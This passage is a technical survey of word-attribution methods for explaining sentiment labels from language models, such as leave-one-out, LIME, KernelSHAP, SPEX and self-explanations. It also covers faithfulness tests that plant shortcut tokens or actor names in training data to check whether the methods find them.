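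For Google, the evidence comes from its developer forum rather than its documentation. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing logprobs were a bug and was told that the change was intended and that "3.X models" no longer return them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that a classifier built on logprobs had stopped working overnight. OpenAI users reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that requests to GPT-5.2 for two or more alternatives caused server errors. An explanation tool that depends on logprobs can therefore fail even if nobody has changed its code.

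If a model returns only a label, a user can estimate the margin by sending the same text many times and counting the answers. With k₊ positive and k₋ negative answers out of N, the estimate and its approximate standard error are

m ≈ ln(k₊ / k₋)

SE ≈ 1 / √(N p(1 − p))

where p is the probability of "positive" when these are the only two answers. With 100 calls, the standard error is 0.2 at p = 0.5 but about 1.0 at p = 0.99. At p = 0.99, all 100 answers are positive more than a third of the time, and the formula then gives no finite value. The method is also expensive, because every shortened version of the text needs its own 100 calls.

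Sending each version only once is cheaper, but the label may change by chance. Users of older models often set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero. But Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature below 1, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting when a GPT-6 model reasons before it answers.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out, which Jain and Wallace used to test attention weights, gives word j the score

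s_j = m(complete text) − m(text without word j)

A positive score means the word made the label more positive. A text of n words needs n + 1 calls, one for the complete text and one for each shortened version.

Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, calls this feature ablation and demonstrates it on Llama 2. Its tutorial advises against always removing single tokens, because the tokenizer splits "Palm" into two pieces that are meaningless on their own, and "Palm" is itself only half of the city name "Palm Coast". Users can define longer segments, which also reduces the number of model calls. For a 400-word review with 20 sentences, removing one sentence at a time takes 21 calls, compared with 401 for removing one word at a time.

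Leave-one-out can miss important words. Captum's example is a model that predicts golf as a hobby if a person is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. For a lawyer in Palm Coast, removing either fact changes nothing because the other is enough, but removing both could sharply lower the probability of golf. Similarly, the adjectives in "superb, moving and masterful", which can all have gradients of zero, can get leave-one-out scores close to zero.

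### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP deal with redundancy by removing several words at once. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), creates many versions of the text with random words missing and gets the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from the words that are present. With the margin as the output, the main part of the calculation is to find the constant b and the word scores w_j that minimise

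Σ_z π(z) [m(z) − b − Σ_j w_j z_j]²

Here z is one version of the text, z_j is 1 if word j is present and 0 if it is missing, and π(z) is the weight of that version in the fit. LIME gives more weight to versions closer to the complete text. It also limits the number of words in the formula to keep the explanation short.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, fits the same kind of formula but chooses the weights so that the scores approximate Shapley values. The Shapley value of a word is its average effect when the words of the text are added one by one, in every possible order:

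φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [m(S with j) − m(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in S. Shapley values are complete, like integrated gradients, and their baseline is the text with all words removed.

To get these values from a linear fit, KernelSHAP gives a version with k of the n words present the weight

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

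where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words. For a six-word text, the weight is 0.167 for versions with one or five words and 0.028 for versions with three. For the empty and the complete text the formula divides by zero, which means that the fit must match those two margins exactly.

| Method | Calls for n words | 20 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 21 | 401 |
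| LIME and KernelSHAP | chosen by the user, at least n + 1 for a full set of scores | 21 or more | 401 or more |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 | about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |

In practice LIME and KernelSHAP need many more calls than the minimum, because scores from a small random sample change from one run to the next.

shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, part of the documentation of another open-source library, runs KernelSHAP on "I really loved this amazing film". The model is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. With 50 calls, "amazing" gets +0.156, "loved" +0.147, "really" +0.137, "I" +0.043, "film" +0.008 and "this" −0.019. These add up to 0.472, the score of the complete sentence relative to one in which a mask token replaces every word. Six words have only 64 possible subsets, so 14 more calls would have given the exact values.

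Shapley values can also score whole segments of a prompt. Captum computes them for four example reviews in a prompt that asks Llama 2 to classify a fifth review, which is positive. All four, including the positive example, made the correct answer less likely. A heat map of only the fifth review would not have shown this.

### "Not good", worked in full

Leave-one-out and Shapley values can give the same word opposite signs even when both are calculated exactly. The text "not good" is short enough to show why. Assume that the model gives these margins, which are invented:

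| Words present | Margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "good" | +2.0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time from the complete text, which has a margin of −1.5. Without "good" the margin is −0.5, so "good" scores −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0. Without "not" the margin is +2.0, so "not" scores −1.5 − 2.0 = −3.5.

A word's Shapley value here is the average change it makes to the margin over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Good" raises the margin from 0 to +2.0 when it comes first and lowers it from −0.5 to −1.5 when it comes after "not". The average of +2.0 and −1.0 is +0.5. "Not" changes the margin by −0.5 when it comes first and by −3.5 when it comes second, which averages −2.0.

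A leave-one-out heat map therefore colours "good" red, while a Shapley heat map colours it green. Neither is wrong, because leave-one-out measures the effect of "good" when "not" is present, while the Shapley value also counts its effect alone.

The disagreement comes from the interaction between the two words, which is the part of the margin that their separate effects do not explain:

I = m(both) − m("good") − m("not") + m(neither) = −1.5 − 2.0 + 0.5 + 0 = −3.0

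The margin is −1.5, the sum of +2.0 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −3.0 for the combination. Shapley values split the −3.0 equally, so "good" gets 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 and "not" gets −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0. Leave-one-out assigns the whole −3.0 to each word, so its scores add up to −4.5, three times the margin.

However the −3.0 is divided, a list of single-word scores cannot show that the words interact. Suppose that in a second model "good" alone has a margin of +0.5, "not" alone has −2.0, and the two together have their sum, −1.5. Its Shapley values are +0.5 and −2.0, the same as the first model's, although the words do not interact. Leave-one-out scores cannot show the interaction either, because the method never tests the text with both words missing. If the first model's margin for that text were +3.0 instead of 0, the interaction would be zero, but the leave-one-out scores would be the same.

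LIME can give "good" either a positive or a negative score. If all four versions have equal weight, "good" gets +0.5 and "not" gets −2.0, the same as the Shapley values. If the weights are 1 for the complete text, 0.5 for each one-word version and 0.1 for the empty version, the scores become −0.4 and −2.9. The colour of "good" in a heat map therefore depends on a software setting that its readers are unlikely to know about.

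### Deleting, masking or replacing a word

The calculation assumed that the model can process a text without "good". In practice, the software must either replace the word or close the gap. The table uses invented margins for the sentence "The film is not good", starting from −2.5 for the complete sentence.

| Change | Margin after the change | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | +3.0 | "not": −5.5 |
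| Replace "not" with a mask token | +1.5 | "not": −4.0 |
| Replace "not" with "very" | +4.0 | "not": −6.5 |
| Delete "good" | −0.5 | "good": −2.0 |
| Replace "good" with "bad" | +1.0 | "good": −3.5 |
| Replace "good" with "watchable" | −3.5 | "good": +1.0 |

In "not good", "good" scores as negative compared with "bad" and positive compared with "watchable", since "not watchable" is a harsher verdict than "not good". Each score depends on the comparison word, as integrated gradients depend on the baseline, so the heat map should be labelled with that word.

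Deletion is the simplest choice and the default for user-defined segments in Captum. It sometimes leaves a normal sentence, such as "The film is good", and sometimes a fragment, such as "The film is not". Bastings and Filippova's warning about strange texts applies to fragments.

Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the other words in their places. Encoders such as BERT and DistilBERT were first trained to predict masked words, so an input with a single mask resembles their training data. But their developers hid only about 15% of the tokens, whereas a random subset leaves out about half of the words on average. The model may also predict that the hidden word in "The film is ... good" is "very" or "not", and the margin then reflects that prediction. Most decoders have no mask token, so users have to delete or replace words instead.

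Replacing words can keep the text natural. In a prompt about a person's hobbies, Captum's tutorial replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle". It also replaces the state, because Seattle in Florida would be another unnatural input, and averages over several replacements so that the result depends less on any one of them. This is harder for reviews, because a replacement for "good" has to fit the grammar and ideally carry no sentiment, and few adjectives do both.

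The choice of all-missing text also affects the scores. shapiq's second example, "This movie was terrible and boring", scores −1.521, while the positive sentence scored only +0.472. Both scores are measured relative to the model's output for six mask tokens. A different baseline would shift both scores equally, which would change their ratio but not the difference of about 2.0 between them. We therefore cannot safely conclude that the model found the negative sentence three times as clear as the positive one.

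### Scoring combinations of words

Interaction methods give the −3.0 for "not good" as a separate score. The shapiq software calculates these scores for pairs of words and draws them as a network, with words as points and interactions as lines between them. In a longer text, the interaction between "not" and "good" can depend on which other words are present, so the software averages it over many subsets of those words.

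Measuring interactions between words is difficult because there are so many combinations. A 400-word review has 79,800 pairs of words and about 10.6 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier interaction methods were limited to about 20 features, the length of one short SST sentence. Its own method handles about 1,000.

The motivating example for SPEX is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Those scores are defensible, since masking "never" turns the label negative, but they puzzle a reader who sees two negative words marked as positive. SPEX gives a score to the pair.

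SPEX describes the model's output for every possible subset S of words as a sum of terms, one for each group of words T:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

In the sentiment experiments, the output f is the logit for "positive". The coefficient F(T) measures the importance of the group T, and its sign in the sum flips once for each word of the group that is present. For the margins of "not good", the coefficients are 0 for the empty group, −0.25 for "good", +1.0 for "not" and −0.75 for the pair. With both words present, the formula gives 0 + 0.25 − 1.0 − 0.75 = −1.5. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction of −3.0.

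A 100-word text has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, and Kang and colleagues rely on nearly all of them being close to zero. They choose the masked versions so that the outputs reveal sums of many coefficients. Because large coefficients are rare, many sums contain only one. The software then shifts the masking pattern in a planned way. Each shift flips or keeps the sign of the large coefficient, depending on which words belong to it, so a series of shifts identifies those words. The small coefficients disturb the signs, so the method recovers the words with an error-correcting code, a technique for reconstructing messages sent over a noisy line.

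To judge an explanation, they check how well it predicts the model's output for 10,000 random masked versions of each text:

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and one that is no better than always guessing the average has 0. The four versions of "not good" show how much a missing interaction can cost:

| Explanation | Predicted margins: neither / "good" / "not" / both | R² |
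|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +3.0 / +2.0 / −0.5 / −1.5 | −0.38 |
| Shapley values | 0 / +0.5 / −2.0 / −1.5 | 0.31 |
| Best linear fit | +0.75 / +1.25 / −1.25 / −0.75 | 0.65 |
| Single words and the pair | 0 / +2.0 / −0.5 / −1.5 | 1.00 |

Shapley values and the best linear fit assign the same scores to the two words here. They differ only in the constant, because Shapley values have to match the empty text exactly. In long reviews the penalty can be much larger, because a typical random version has half the words and is far from both the empty text and the full text, which Shapley values match.

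Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with a fine-tuned DistilBERT on IMDb reviews, adding SST sentences to cover short texts. On short texts, it predicted the masked outputs about as well as methods that enumerate every combination, and it handled longer texts without a sharp rise in running time. On texts too long for those methods, it predicted better than any method that scores single words, by up to 20% across the study's three datasets. In a test related to comprehensiveness, they also removed the words that each method rated most influential. On short sentiment texts, SPEX did about as well in this test as methods that score all pairs of words.

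Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for a text with 100 features. Their own method needs about a tenth as many for equally good predictions. It relies on the fact that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In a sample of 20 texts from a sentiment and an image-captioning task, they found that this held for more than 80% of the smaller groups they checked.

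ProxySPEX collects the model's outputs for versions of the input with random words masked, then trains gradient boosted trees to predict those outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree checks whether one word is present and then, depending on the result, whether another is, so it captures nested combinations easily. ProxySPEX then extracts the coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to predict the outputs as well as the full set.

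Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on IMDb reviews of 256 to 512 words, again with DistilBERT. They compared it with LASSO, a linear fit similar to LIME's that sets many of the scores to zero. LASSO stopped improving after a certain number of calls because a linear formula cannot represent interactions, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. They left out SHAP because its R² in earlier tests was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average.

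They used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masked versions per text. For a 400-word review, that is about 6,900 to 27,700 calls. If each prompt has 600 tokens, explaining one label takes 4 to 17 million input tokens. This is feasible with DistilBERT on a local computer but hard to justify for routine labels from a paid model, particularly one that returns no logprobs.

These sentiment results come from a small fine-tuned encoder. Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a closed model, GPT-4o mini, but on a logic puzzle. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and the model still chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to both occurrences of "trolley". SPEX identified a combination of these two words with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle.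 The experiment used the logit for the answer "true", and newer closed models often don't provide this kind of information.

The number of calls is one of several obstacles. A high R² means that the explanation predicts the model's output well on texts with about half the words missing, but few users submit such texts. Kang and colleagues add that SPEX can fail if many interactions matter at once, and that people need time to make sense of a list of interactions. Two hundred coefficients are far fewer than 2⁴⁰⁰, but still far too many for a manager who wants to know why a review was classified as negative.

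### VISTA and the embedding of the prompt

VISTA, which Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, developed at the software company Infosys, also removes one word at a time but makes no calls to the language model. It looks up each word in GloVe, an older collection of word embeddings with 50 numbers per word, and adds the vectors up to represent the whole prompt. It then subtracts one word's vector e_k from the sum E and measures the change:

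Angular score = (1 − cos θ) / 2

Magnitude score = | ‖E‖ − ‖E − e_k‖ | / ‖E‖

Here θ is the angle between E and E − e_k. A third score adds up the sizes of the word's 50 numbers, giving extra weight to those whose sign is opposite to the corresponding number in E. VISTA multiplies the three scores to get the word's importance.

This is fast and takes almost no compute, but it measures how much the word changes the embedding of the prompt, not how much it changes the label, so two models that disagree about a review get the same map. Word order does not affect the scores either, since a sum is the same in any order. Each word gets the same score in "Good, not bad" as in "Bad, not good", even though the two phrases have opposite polarity.

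The method is particularly weak on negation. It multiplies three scores, so two low scores can cancel out a high one. Ahmed and colleagues say that "not" might have low angular and magnitude scores in a sentence but a high third score, which they expect to give the word the weight it deserves. But scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 15 would give a product of only 0.04, compared with 10.60 for "AI" in their worked example. They also allow the software to drop stopwords (common words such as "the"), and many stopword lists include "not".

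An additional step uses a statistical model that accounts for the word's position, but this model is trained on VISTA's own rankings, so it adds no information about the language model. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that GloVe vectors ignore context and that the method does not represent interactions between words. They did not compare the scores with any model's sentiment labels. A VISTA map may help someone edit a prompt, but it is not evidence of why a model labelled a text negative.

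### Asking the model which words mattered

A user can ask a chatbot to label a review and list the words that decided the label, in a single call and without other software. This list, called a self-explanation, is generated text, like the label. The model may name "dull" and "lifeless" because people usually give such reasons, even if its label depended on the rating "2/10".

Asking for an explanation can also change the label if the model lists the words first, because the label then depends partly on the list. A list given after the label cannot have influenced it.

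Early studies on sentiment gave mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score the words of SST sentences. Its scores did about as well as leave-one-out and LIME on tests of faithfulness, but often marked different words as important. This may be because several sets of words can support the same label, or because the tests could not separate good explanations from mediocre ones.

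Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), had models check their own lists of important words. If the listed words were necessary for the label, the model should no longer reach it once they are hidden. For sentiment in IMDb reviews, these lists were the most faithful kind of self-explanation for Mistral, while Llama 2 did best with counterfactuals, which are versions of the review edited to get the opposite label. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

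In the more recent *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied a different task, in which models decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. They asked three language models, across ten datasets, to score each token or field and to give changes that would reverse the decision. The self-explanations were often unstable under different prompts and only weakly faithful, and they poorly matched the evidence on which changes actually reversed a decision. Methods that repeatedly changed the input and observed the output were much more trustworthy, but they required too much computation to be practical with large models.

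The instability is a concern for sentiment too, because a user who rewords the request may get a different list for the same label. It may not happen as often with reviews as with record matching, or it may happen more often, because the tasks differ. Matching two records may depend on one digit of a model number, whereas a review usually contains several words that any reader would recognise as praise or complaint. A model can name those words without any insight into its own computation, so its list may look convincing and even pass a removal test.

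Teofili and colleagues therefore use the self-explanation only as a starting point. Their hybrid method, Ellmer, uses it to guide the search for inputs to test. Its explanations were similar in quality to those from the more expensive methods, at as little as a tenth of the cost.

To try the same idea on reviews, a user could ask the model for the ten most important words in a 400-word review and run leave-one-out on only those, which takes 12 calls in total instead of 401. Testing all 45 pairs of those words would take another 45 calls and could reveal words that act together, such as "not good". But the search would cover only the words the model named. If the label depended on "February" and the model left it off the list, the user would not find out.

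## How faithfulness is tested, and how the methods score on sentiment

Nobody has a record of which words a language model used to choose a label, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. In most tests, they delete the words a method ranks highest, or delete everything else, and measure how the model's answer changes. In other tests, they train a model to rely on a particular word and check whether the method finds it. The results depend heavily on the test, and some tests rank the same methods in nearly opposite orders.

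### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two common measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Both start from p(x), the probability of the label that the model chose for the complete text x:

Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without the top-ranked words)

Sufficiency = p(x) − p(top-ranked words only)

Suppose a model labels a review positive with a probability of 0.95. The probability falls to 0.40 without the top-ranked words and to 0.90 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.55, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because the prediction depends on the top-ranked words and little else.

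The result depends on how many words count as top-ranked. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averaged results over the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. In fairly simple networks with an attention layer, comprehensiveness was 0.060 for random scores, 0.248 for attention weights and 0.370 for integrated gradients. Sufficiency was 0.226, 0.105 and −0.004, in the same order. The negative figure means the networks were slightly more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole text. The averages cover nine datasets, only two of which are about sentiment.

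ERASER also contains texts in which people marked the words that justify the label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with good scores on tests of the model often fail to find the words people marked. Those methods may still be faithful, since a model can base its decision on different words than a person would.

Both measures can mislead when a review repeats itself. Removing one of several words of praise may hardly change the probability, as with leave-one-out, and Raiyan and colleagues' results suggest that even a random selection can score well on sufficiency. Shortened texts are also unnatural, which may account for part of any change in the label.

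### Soft perturbation and the number of words kept

A fixed cut-off ignores most of the information in a heat map, so two words with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 count the same if both are in the top 10%. Soft perturbation uses the scores themselves, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, the software keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its rescaled score and otherwise sets it to zero. To test comprehensiveness, it sets each embedding to zero with that probability.

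The software then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(p_i q_i))

The distance is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 if they do not overlap. With Δ₀ as the distance when all embeddings are zero, the two scores are

Soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_kept) / Δ₀

Soft comprehensiveness = Δ_removed / Δ₀

Δ_kept and Δ_removed are the distances in the two tests. High values are good for both scores, whereas ERASER's sufficiency should be low.

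Huang and Chan, who developed Grad-ELLM, found a flaw in this procedure. A method with higher scores on average keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, which raises both results regardless of whether it chose the right words. Their figures for IMDb reviews and Llama-3.1-8B show the effect on sufficiency:

| Source of the scores | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
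|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Value zeroing sets the value vectors of one token at a time to zero and measures the effect. Random numbers scored better than value zeroing and the other three established methods in the table, presumably because the random numbers left at least about four times as many words in place.

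Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed target π. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 keep two of four words on average. With a target of 0.33, α is 2 and the scores become 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01. The ranking stays the same, but the expected number of words kept falls to 1.32. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

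### Llama and Mistral on film reviews

Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with the correction on their samples from SST-2 and IMDb. Each cell shows comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, and higher is better for both.

| Source of the scores | Llama, SST-2 | Llama, IMDb | Mistral, SST-2 | Mistral, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.318 / 0.549 | 0.422 / 0.557 | 0.560 / 0.337 | 0.618 / 0.293 |
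| Attention (last layer) | 0.165 / 0.361 | 0.375 / 0.526 | 0.200 / 0.304 | 0.346 / 0.425 |
| Saliency | 0.253 / 0.503 | 0.296 / 0.420 | 0.347 / 0.413 | 0.388 / 0.402 |
| Input times gradient | 0.258 / 0.493 | 0.273 / 0.384 | 0.277 / 0.297 | 0.422 / 0.431 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.276 / 0.526 | 0.293 / 0.412 | 0.366 / 0.357 | 0.357 / 0.362 |
| Value zeroing | 0.136 / 0.325 | 0.271 / 0.398 | 0.099 / 0.249 | 0.065 / 0.369 |
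| Grad-ELLM | 0.304 / 0.563 | 0.430 / 0.572 | 0.464 / 0.396 | 0.530 / 0.400 |

On comprehensiveness, random numbers beat every method on SST-2 with both models, and on IMDb with Mistral. On IMDb with Llama, only Grad-ELLM beat random numbers, by 0.008. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage over the other methods, because Huang and Chan used these same measures to choose its number of layers.

The sufficiency results differ between the models. With Llama, random numbers again beat every method except Grad-ELLM. With Mistral, every method beat random numbers on IMDb, attention by a wide margin (0.425 against 0.293). On SST-2, attention scored slightly below random numbers, and saliency did best.

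In an appendix, Huang and Chan repeat the test with Llama-3.1-70B, compressed to four bits per weight to fit on one graphics card. Attention now had the highest comprehensiveness of all methods, with 0.334 on SST-2 and 0.211 on IMDb, compared with 0.308 and 0.182 for random numbers. Integrated gradients had the highest sufficiency, with 0.684 and 0.745, compared with 0.595 and 0.707 for random numbers. Saliency and input times gradient still had lower comprehensiveness than random numbers. There is no obvious reason why attention should explain a large Llama so much better than a small one, so the change of rank is a reason to suspect the measure.

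### Are the methods or the measure at fault?

Using random scores means removing words at random. If a method does worse than that, either it picks words that matter less than average, or the measure responds to something other than how much the words matter for the label. Huang and Chan's appendix has three more tests of the same models, which help separate these two explanations.

In the deletion test, the software removes tokens in steps of 5%, starting with the highest scores, and records how often the label changes. The insertion test adds tokens back in the same order, and a low result is good because the original label should return quickly. A third test repeats soft perturbation with the attention weights fixed at their values for the original text. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on SST-2:

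| Source of the scores | Soft comprehensiveness | Same, with fixed attention | Deletion | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.318 | 0.504 | 0.287 | 0.258 |
| Attention | 0.165 | 0.505 | 0.331 | 0.182 |
| Saliency | 0.253 | 0.501 | 0.274 | 0.222 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.276 | 0.524 | 0.282 | 0.217 |
| Value zeroing | 0.136 | 0.533 | 0.346 | 0.175 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.304 | 0.519 | 0.325 | 0.216 |

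Value zeroing ranks last in the first column and first in the other three. Attention also does much better when the test counts label changes. These two methods evidently find words that matter to the label, so their low soft comprehensiveness is due more to the measure than to the methods. The gradient methods look weaker. Saliency and integrated gradients clearly beat random numbers on insertion but do no better than random on deletion.

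Holding the attention weights fixed removes most of the lead that random numbers had with Llama, so part of that lead came from the model redirecting its attention when some embeddings were blank. With Mistral on SST-2, random numbers lose their lead, scoring 1.031 to Grad-ELLM's 1.076, but they still score well above attention at 0.711. A score above 1 means that removing part of the text moved the output further than removing all of it, which is strange for a measure of how much information is missing.

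The Hellinger distance may contribute to the problem, because it covers the whole vocabulary and not just the two labels. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 and "Negative" 0.1. If a perturbed text changes both to 0.5, the model no longer favors either label, and the distance is 0.32. If the perturbed text instead makes the model start some other reply half of the time, the two labels' probabilities fall to 0.45 and 0.05, and the distance is 0.54. The polarity margin is still the same as for the original text, so a test that used the margin would ignore this second change.

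Huang and Chan suggest instead that Mistral's design spreads importance over many tokens, so random removal does more damage than removing a few selected words. This cannot be the whole explanation, because random numbers also come first on SST-2 with Llama. Huang and Chan also argue that their measures do not simply reward maps that spread importance widely, because random numbers spread it most and perform poorly. Their own results contradict this for comprehensiveness on film reviews.

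### Testing the sign of a score

A method can find an important word and still be wrong about its direction. Liu and colleagues developed a test for this, which they call polarity consistency. It takes the word x* with the largest score, ignoring the sign, and measures the change in the probability of the model's label when that word is missing:

ΔC = p(x) − p(x without x*)

A positive score means the word should support the label, so ΔC should be positive too. If the signs differ, the result counts as a violation. To reduce the influence of any one removal method, Liu and colleagues averaged over three: deleting the word, replacing it with a mask token, and setting its attention weight to zero.

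The sentiment tests used recurrent and convolutional networks, with five-level labels for SST sentences and Yelp reviews. The transformers answered questions about images, so their results are only indirect evidence about language models. The table gives the share of violations, averaged over all tasks.

| Method | Simpler attention models | Transformers (image questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
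| Attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention times vector norm | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Input times gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention times gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Chefer and colleagues' later method | not applicable | 21.2% |

Attention weights are never negative, so a violation means the word with the most attention worked against the label. This happened in almost a third of cases in the simpler models. One Yelp review contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model labelled the review negative, but raw attention gave both phrases the same sign.

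Multiplying attention by its gradient greatly reduced violations, from 31% to 2% on Yelp. Liu and colleagues conclude that a method must distinguish supporting words from opposing ones. Their comparison suggests that this is only part of the reason for the improvement. Using the size of the gradient without its sign still reduced violations to 15%, about the same as using only the sign (16%). The gradient therefore also helps by changing which word ranks highest.

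Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect these errors. In one of the image models, Liu and colleagues compared samples with few and many violations and found nearly the same scores on both measures. They suggest that one word with the wrong sign has little effect when a test removes many words together. They also found that, for almost every method, violations on SST and Yelp increased as they added layers to the networks. The problem may therefore be worse in language models, which have far more layers.

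The polarity test ignores the size of the change, so a rise in confidence from 0.900 to 0.901 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.9. It also checks only the top word. In the earlier "not good" example, Shapley values gave "not" −2.0 and "good" +0.5. The map passes because removing "not" makes the text less negative. The test doesn't check "good", and removing that word also makes the text less negative, moving the margin from −1.5 to −0.5, even though its score is positive.

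### Planting words with a known effect

Removal tests score an explanation by how the model's output changes when the text is altered. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided this by training models to rely on planted tokens. They invented tokens that do not occur in the data, such as "#0" and "#1", inserted them into copies of real reviews, and labeled each copy according to the tokens. These copies made the training set 20% larger.

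They used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, a single token decides the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. The last two resemble a rating such as "3 out of 10", where no single token determines the label. Earlier studies had found that when an IMDb review contained such a rating, BERT classifiers largely ignored the rest of the review.

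Before testing the attribution methods, Bastings and colleagues checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts with planted tokens, the models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original reviews were 50% accurate, so nothing else in those texts could reveal the label. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one for the single-token rule and the top two for the others.

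| Method, applied to BERT | SST-2: single / context / order | IMDb: single / context / order |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 |
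| Input times gradient | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 |

Saliency, the simplest method, was the best for BERT, even though it cannot show whether a word is positive or negative. Integrated gradients did much worse. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped, and the choice of baseline mattered far more. Saliency's precision fell to about 0.4 when it was calculated from the mean of the numbers in each gradient instead of the gradient's length, a detail most users would never notice.

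Normalisation may explain the poor results for input times gradient. BERT normalises each embedding before the first layer, and multiplying a gradient by its input across such a step can make the contributions cancel, as in the earlier example with the vector (3, 4). Bastings and colleagues do not give this explanation, but they suggest that saliency works well for BERT because residual connections make its gradients less noisy.

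The ranking changed for a recurrent network. Input times gradient found the single token every time, while saliency scored only about 0.5 on the two-token rules, as a method would if it always found one token and missed the other. A method that scores well on one model or rule may therefore not score well on another. Bastings and colleagues also trained only one copy of each model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

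*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that planted tokens, unlike human marks, provide a known answer. But they make the task unusually easy. In an ordinary review, dozens of words may each shift the margin a little, and a method that finds one decisive token may still misjudge how much each of those words contributed.

### Actor names in GPT-2

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, ran a similar test on a decoder, with less artificial clues. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on short extracts from IMDb reviews and inserted the name of one actor into some positive reviews and the name of another into some negative ones. The planted names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but had a large effect:

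| Correct label | Accuracy with the "good" actor | With the original name | With the "bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the planted actor names appeared in 1% of the reviews, the model misclassified every review in which the name was associated with the wrong label. When a name was rarer and matched its usual label only 80% of the time, accuracy still fell by 4% on reviews where the name and label did not match.

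They then took 1,000 positive reviews and inserted either the "bad" actor or a random name. A useful method should give the "bad" actor a clearly higher score. They compared integrated gradients and LIME with their own method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which selects the heads that most affect the margin and scores each token as

HTA_i = Σ_heads (attention weight on i) × (effect of i's value vector on the margin)

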